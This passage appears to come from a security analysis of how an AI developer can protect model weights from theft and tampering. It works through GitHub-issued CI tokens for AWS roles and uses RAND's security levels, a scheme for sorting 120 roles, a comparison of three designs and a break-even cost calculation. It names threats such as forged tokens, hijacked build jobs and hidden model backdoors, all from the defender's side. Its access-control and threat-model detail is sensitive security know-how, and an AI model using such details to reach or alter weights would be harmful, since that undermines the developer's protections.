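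RAND's method still adds a defence at the first level where the attack scores above 1, which for this column is SL3. A company that wants to stop criminal groups should therefore already have some protection against forged tokens.

The issuer is most likely to become the weakest point at SL4, because by then the company has tightened its roles and protected its jobs, while GitHub's key is as safe as before. This is a judgement, not one of RAND's scores. A break-in at a CI provider could also count as an attack on a supplier's service, which RAND already scores 4 at SL3, but the intruder might not reach the signing key.

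RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The example company might count an exact branch condition, an environment approval and a Sigstore signature as three layers. All three rely on GitHub, so they amount to at most one layer against a forger. A network condition on weight storage would add a layer that GitHub doesn't control.

These levels are only a rough guide. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

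#### What the newer standards add

At SL5, systems that use the weights should not rely on a shared CI issuer. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network with no outside connection, where these systems sit in separate enclaves that run only tested and signed code, and critical operations need two people's approval. A system on that network can't fetch GitHub's JWKS. The company also has to choose a signing key for the code it admits, and using a certificate based on GitHub's tokens would make it depend on GitHub's issuer again.

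The standard is a preliminary draft for measures that take years to prepare. It is meant to let AI developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, but that doesn't mean either company endorses the design or works this way.

Tampering, such as hiding a backdoor in a model, is a concern as well as theft. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes matching levels of protection against tampering and recommends that NIST develop voluntary standards for AI developers. Even if the 15 roles that can change production can't read any weight files, a forger could use one to replace a model or the software around it.

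### Sorting the 120 roles

The company doesn't need one answer for every role. Each role's owner can go through these questions in order and stop at the first yes:

1. **Can the role read weights?** This includes backups, training checkpoints and any key that decrypts them. If so, remove its trust in GitHub.
2. **Can it change who reads them?** It may be able to create roles, edit trust policies, change storage rules or start a machine that has a more powerful role. If so, take that permission away and give it to people who need a second person's approval.
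3. **Can it deploy software to a system that holds weights, or replace the weights themselves?** If so, move that deployment to a route that accepts only code signed by reviewers.
4. **Can it do none of these?** Then it can keep using GitHub, with an exact subject condition, one-hour sessions and only the permissions its job needs.

If a job can't work without a permission covered by the second question, its role should leave GitHub too. For the first question, it's worth searching for forgotten copies of the weights, because RAND treats less protected copies as a separate way in and scores them 5 for both groups of state attackers.

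Suppose the example company's owners answer the questions as follows:

| What the role can do | Roles | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read weights | 3 | Replace with a deployment service inside AWS |
| Change production, including permissions | 2 | Remove the power over permissions and keep GitHub |
| Deploy to servers that hold weights | 4 | Move to the route for reviewer-signed code |
| Change other production systems | 9 | Keep GitHub with tighter limits |
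| None of these | 102 | Keep GitHub with tighter limits |

Seven roles stop trusting GitHub, and the other 113 continue to use it. Moving all 18 sensitive roles to a private issuer would have included 11 that don't need to move to protect the weights.

The 102 ordinary roles are worth reviewing again if any of them can read training code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies five similar levels to the methods that make a model better. Those methods can be in source code, documents or people's heads, and a few lines of code may be enough to reveal one. If the code is on GitHub, changing the issuer for AWS roles doesn't protect it. The company would have to limit who can open those repositories, or move them.

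### Comparing three designs

The company could keep GitHub's issuer and tighten every role, set up a private issuer for the 18 sensitive roles, or stop CI jobs from reaching weights. The comparison below assumes that the company carries out each design properly and, in particular, that the private issuer identifies jobs without relying on GitHub's tokens.

| | Stay and harden | Private issuer for 18 roles | No CI access to weights |
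|---|---|---|---|
| Forged GitHub token | Only checks outside the token can stop it | Doesn't work for the 18 roles | Can't be used to read weights |
| Hijacked genuine job | Can do what its role allows, from inside the company's network | The same, if the job can still get a token | Can ask for an unwanted deployment, but can't read weights |
| Main cost | Reviewing 120 roles and running machines for the weight jobs | Trained staff on call, a hardware module and separate deployment machines | Building a deployment service and a slower way to update it |
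| New failures | A wrong condition blocks a real deployment | A stolen company key, a changed JWKS, a lapsed domain or an issuer outage | A flaw in the deployment service, or a delayed urgent fix |

The best choice for the example company is to end CI access to weights and harden everything else. This prevents a forged token from giving direct access to the weights, which hardening alone can't do. It also addresses hijacked jobs, which appear far more often in the public record. A private issuer does little about hijacked jobs unless the company also changes what its jobs can run.

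The deployment service doesn't need a new OIDC issuer because AWS gives its machine a role directly. The service should have no internet connection, or only a slow one. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to copy. The service can still copy weights to the company's own servers at full speed. Some of RAND's experts thought limits of this kind were extremely useful, while others thought they would hurt legitimate work without stopping thieves. A service that only sends weights to a fixed list of internal servers is one of the easier places to try them.

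The design also allows the developer to add stronger protection later. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes separate systems connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. That would be hard to add if ordinary build jobs could still read the weight files.

The company can start with changes that are easy to reverse. It can shorten sessions, tighten subject conditions and remove the permission to create roles while it builds the deployment service. Once the service has handled several real deployments, the company can remove GitHub from the trust policies of the three weight roles.

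### What would reverse the choice

Money matters less than the company's ability to protect a key. Suppose a private issuer costs $1 million a year, and the company would lose $200 million if someone stole its weights. RAND cites a reported training cost of nearly that much for Google's Gemini Ultra. The issuer pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than:

**$1 million ÷ $200 million = 0.5 percentage points**

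The figure rises to about 1.3 points if the loss is $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, and falls to 0.1 points if the loss is $1 billion. Training cost is a stand-in for the loss, which could be much larger if a stolen model endangered the public.

Suppose the chance of theft through GitHub's key is 1% a year. If the chance through the company's own issuer would be 0.2%, moving lowers the risk by 0.8 percentage points and makes sense if a theft would cost more than $125 million. If the chance would be 3%, moving raises the risk and isn't worth doing even if it's free. Nobody knows the true figures, so the company should ask whether it could do better than GitHub before it spends much time estimating the cost.

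A private issuer becomes more attractive if many jobs need the weights. A company might test new code against its weights hundreds of times a day, which is too often for reviewers to sign every version. It could instead run those tests on dedicated, isolated machines that are identified by a private issuer and blocked from sending weight files out. A private issuer is also more attractive to a company that already runs GitLab with trained staff, because it already pays much of the cost.

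The decision also depends on which attackers the company expects. A company that has to withstand standard state operations should consider moving all its production roles off GitHub's issuer. SL4 calls for four independent layers, and an attacker may find a way from an ordinary production system to the weights. A small company with no one to respond to alerts at night should probably stay on the shared issuer and work on permissions instead.

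Staying with the shared issuer would also be safer if GitHub gave each customer a separate signing key, as the Cyber Safety Review Board suggested. If evidence emerges that someone has copied GitHub's current key, the AI developer should block GitHub tokens at once, without waiting for a new issuer.

Finally, a developer that publishes its weights has no reason to protect copies of them from theft, so roles that can only read the files no longer need special treatment. The developer still has to prevent tampering with the official release, so the roles that can replace the files become the most sensitive.
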